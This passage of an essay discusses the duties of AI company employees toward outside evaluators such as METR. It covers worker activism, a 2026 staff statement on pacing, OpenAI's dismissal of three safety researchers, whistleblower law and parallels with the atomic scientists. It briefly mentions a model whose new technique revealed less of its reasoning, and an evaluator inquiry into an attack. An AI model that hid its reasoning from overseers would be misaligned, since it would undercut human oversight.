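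An engineer who sincerely believes in openness may still not know whether to describe a model's architecture to an evaluator such as METR, because the principle is vague. Some engineers who accept it will say too much and others too little. A list of what evaluators may see would help them more than a course in ethics.

Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, doubts that governance alone can make AI development responsible, because governments often gain more from relying on powerful companies than from restraining them. Reis looks instead to the researchers and engineers who build AI, whose scarce skills give them bargaining power. In 2018, for instance, Google employees pressed the company to abandon Project Maven, a contract with the US Defense Department, and Google let the contract lapse.

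Reis admits that such resistance seems to have weakened since then. The paper proposes working with AI staff on tools that help them reflect on their work and act together, but nobody has yet shown that this would change what a company does. Stopping one contract is also easier than building an institution, which needs years of support.

Still, somebody has to explain the danger to legislators, draft binding rules and keep pressing for them, and the people who understand a new technology best are often the ones who built it. If Maclure and Morin-Martel are right about the importance of institutions, a researcher who wants to act ethically has a reason to put some effort into institutions as well as personal conduct.

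### The atomic scientists

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, sent the government the Franck Report. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan could start an arms race and make international control of atomic weapons harder. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki two months later.

After the war, scientists from the project formed what became the Federation of American Scientists and lobbied Congress. Many opposed a bill they thought would give the army too much control over atomic research. They largely succeeded. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control to a civilian commission, although it imposed stricter secrecy than many of the scientists wanted.

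They failed to get international control. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, helped write a plan for an international authority that would run the most dangerous activities, such as mining uranium and producing bomb material. The American envoy Bernard Baruch added penalties that no great power could veto, and took the revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union rejected it and wanted a ban on the weapons first. The talks ended without agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. In 1954 the US government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, after hearings that covered his past links with Communists and his opposition to a rapid programme to build the hydrogen bomb.

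The scientists' expertise got officials in Washington to listen to them, but it couldn't make two hostile governments trust each other. They may still have had a duty to try, since nobody knew in 1945 that the talks would fail, and the campaign helped make international inspection a serious proposal. But its failure is a reason not to expect too much from a campaign by experts, especially one that depends on agreement between rival countries.

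AI researchers have one advantage over the physicists in that they work for companies that can let in outside evaluators now, without a law or a treaty. By late 1945 the bombs belonged to a government, and the scientists could only try to persuade it. AI researchers can press their own employers for oversight while diplomats work on the harder problem of international agreement.

### What AI staff have done

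On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for people to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

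A copy of the list from the day of publication (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later reached 1,386, according to Jasmine Wang of OpenAI (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). Wang guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier lab employees, which is probably too high. By the first evening, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's had signed, according to a tally based on LinkedIn's staff numbers (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

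Signing was fairly safe, because several of the signatories' bosses signed too and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Even so, almost a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some feared consequences.

A signature also means less from an executive than from a junior engineer, who may have few other ways to help. Amodei could open Anthropic to evaluators, as he did a few months later. An executive who signed such a statement but then kept evaluators out would have done very little of what they owe.

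The statement's wording was cautious. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, accused the signatories of "softpedaling" the danger and asked how oversight would solve the problem. Thezvi agreed that the statement was milder than the facts warrant but thought a blunter one would have attracted fewer signatures. The milder wording seems right, because the statement was meant to show how many people in the industry wanted the same thing. The statement has not yet produced the tools its signatories asked for. The White House accord, two months later, provided for outside assessment of each company's controls but not for a coordinated slowdown.

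The resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the statement, may have had more effect. Coxon was alarmed by METR's report on the Hugging Face attack and resigned days after it came out, warning publicly that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance that their products would wipe out humanity. Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing soon afterwards, though they may have had other reasons, since Amodei had already signed the July statement.

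Employees of leading AI companies have donated to AVERI, which campaigns for audits of AI companies. Their donations were part of the $7.5 million it had raised by its launch, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Miles Brundage, AVERI's founder, called these donors "people who know where the bodies are buried". Their donations are some evidence that insiders think their employers need more scrutiny, but The Decoder doesn't report how many gave or how much. METR turns down donations from AI company employees, so those who want to support it have to find another way.

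### The dismissals at OpenAI

Dealing with outside evaluators can be much riskier than signing a statement. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees. They were Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

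The dismissals followed a leak. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI suspected the three of passing secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had hired to help with its investigation. According to the Hindustan Times story, security staff asked to see their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later. They deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

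By their accounts, OpenAI gave each of them a different explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni recalls being accused of talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI objected that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting, asked the company to remove it, and reported the incident when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

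OpenAI gives a different account. Its research leaders wrote that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what the three had described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints their statement in full. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not published the details, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

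Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI is entitled to dismiss people who leak the design of a model, and Anthropic also forbids its staff to discuss model architectures with METR. But if the researchers' account is accurate, OpenAI punished some of the people who made outside scrutiny possible. Either way, the remaining employees know that contact with an evaluator can get them fired, but not which kind of contact is forbidden. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang worries employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

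In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to set out clearly how employees may work with them. Maclure and Morin-Martel's argument favours this sort of rule. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Later in October, it announced that it had run a pilot with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

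OpenAI could do more to reassure its staff without publishing anyone's employment record. It could show the evidence in confidence to an independent lawyer, who would report only whether the evidence justified the dismissals.

### What whistleblower law protects

The law gives AI employees some protection, but not much for talking to evaluators. California's SB 53 protects any employee of a frontier developer who reports a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself, to the authorities. It also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law.

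A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion in property. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* objects that employees can rarely calculate whether a new technology's risks meet this threshold, and may therefore stay silent. SB 53's protections also exclude contractors and outside evaluators, although developers rely on both to test their models.

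The law protects employees who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or certain colleagues who can investigate, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. METR is not on that list, so an employee who warned it of a catastrophic risk could apparently fall outside this protection.

The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for punishing a whistleblower. A developer with yearly revenue of $500 million, the threshold at which SB 53's strictest rules apply, takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. The employee can also sue for damages, which might cost the company far more. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and tell their boards every quarter what employees have reported through it.

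No federal law deals specifically with AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, even if the danger breaks no law. The bill was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

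Companies have also used money to keep people quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Few people could take that risk, and the law did little to reduce it.

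### Butlin and Lappas on AI consciousness

The clearest request that researchers support outside bodies comes from a neighbouring field, research on AI consciousness. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) consider what organisations should do if AI systems might become conscious, meaning that they would have their own experiences. If such systems could suffer, a company might create and mistreat very large numbers of them, perhaps without knowing it. The paper proposes five principles for companies, academic laboratories and independent researchers, covering the aims of research, when to build possibly conscious systems, gradual progress with outside advice, the sharing of knowledge, and honest communication.

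Butlin and Lappas expect some organisations to adopt such principles sincerely and abandon them later. A company that finds signs of consciousness in a profitable product has a strong reason to ignore them, and every research group has to please its funders. They therefore suggest that organisations make a public commitment and help establish or support outside bodies while their intentions are good. A large company could, for example, fund outside research on the ethics of AI consciousness, or spin out a company that tests for consciousness. Outside bodies could audit the research and tell the public things that a large company would find difficult to say.

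Someone who runs a laboratory may trust their own judgement today but doubt what they, or their successor, will do when a launch is worth billions. Supporting an outside body now makes it harder to behave badly later. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of justice, and it also applies to ordinary safety testing, which Butlin and Lappas treat as a separate but complementary subject.

Their condition is that outside bodies be as independent as possible from the organisations they audit or criticise. Their example is an auditor with several competing companies as clients. Having several clients helps, since no single one could then ruin the auditor, but it isn't enough. The auditors in Gujarat also had several clients, but still reported false readings as long as the factories chose and paid them.

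Butlin and Lappas say organisations should consider these steps, but concede that the steps may fail where the incentives to behave irresponsibly are strong. They expect that laws will probably be needed too. Their own position illustrates how hard it is to be independent in a small field. The paper discloses that Conscium, a company that works on AI consciousness, paid for Butlin's work on it and is one of Lappas's employers.

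### What is required and what is optional

Employees who deal with evaluators must not deceive them. This is a negative duty, so serious personal hardship is a poor excuse for breaking it. An engineer whose manager orders him to give METR false results has to refuse, even if he may lose his job.

Honesty doesn't require employees to reveal everything they know. They have usually promised to keep their employer's secrets, and some secrets would help thieves or competitors. An engineer can tell an evaluator "I'm not allowed to answer that", which is truthful and shows the evaluator the limits of its access. But a promise of confidentiality can't oblige anyone to leave a false impression about a serious danger. If the engineer's silence would leave such an impression, he should correct it through his superiors or, if they refuse, through the authorities.

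Employees also must not obstruct evaluators, for example by deleting records of a failed test. For managers, this includes not punishing people who answer evaluators honestly. Academics who test models have a similar duty to disclose who paid for their work.

Whether an employee must go further depends on the danger, the likely benefit of acting and the risk to the employee. Somebody who notices a serious fault should normally report it internally, which is part of the job. Reporting it to the attorney general is riskier, and a new employee on a temporary visa can reasonably hesitate longer than a colleague who could retire tomorrow. That hesitation becomes harder to defend if many lives are at stake and nobody else knows.

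Acting together lowers the risk to each employee. If a company would dismiss only one person over a protest, someone who protests alone is certain to lose the job, but each of fifty protesters has on average a 2 per cent chance of losing it. An employee who can't be expected to act alone in demanding better access for evaluators may therefore be expected to join forty-nine colleagues who demand it.

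Resigning in protest, as Coxon did, is admirable but usually optional. It may not be the best choice, because a careful researcher who leaves can no longer argue for more access from inside, and a less careful one may take over the work. No one can normally demand that an employee give up a fortune to be free to speak, as Kokotajlo was prepared to do, or leave a developer for a lower salary at an evaluator. A well-paid employee may have a duty to give some money to good causes, but AVERI has no special claim to it.

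Senior executives have fewer options of this kind. A junior researcher may need courage to press the company to admit evaluators, but for an executive with the authority to admit them, doing so is an ordinary work decision. An executive who has that authority and agrees that the company owes evaluators access must either grant it or explain what prevents it.
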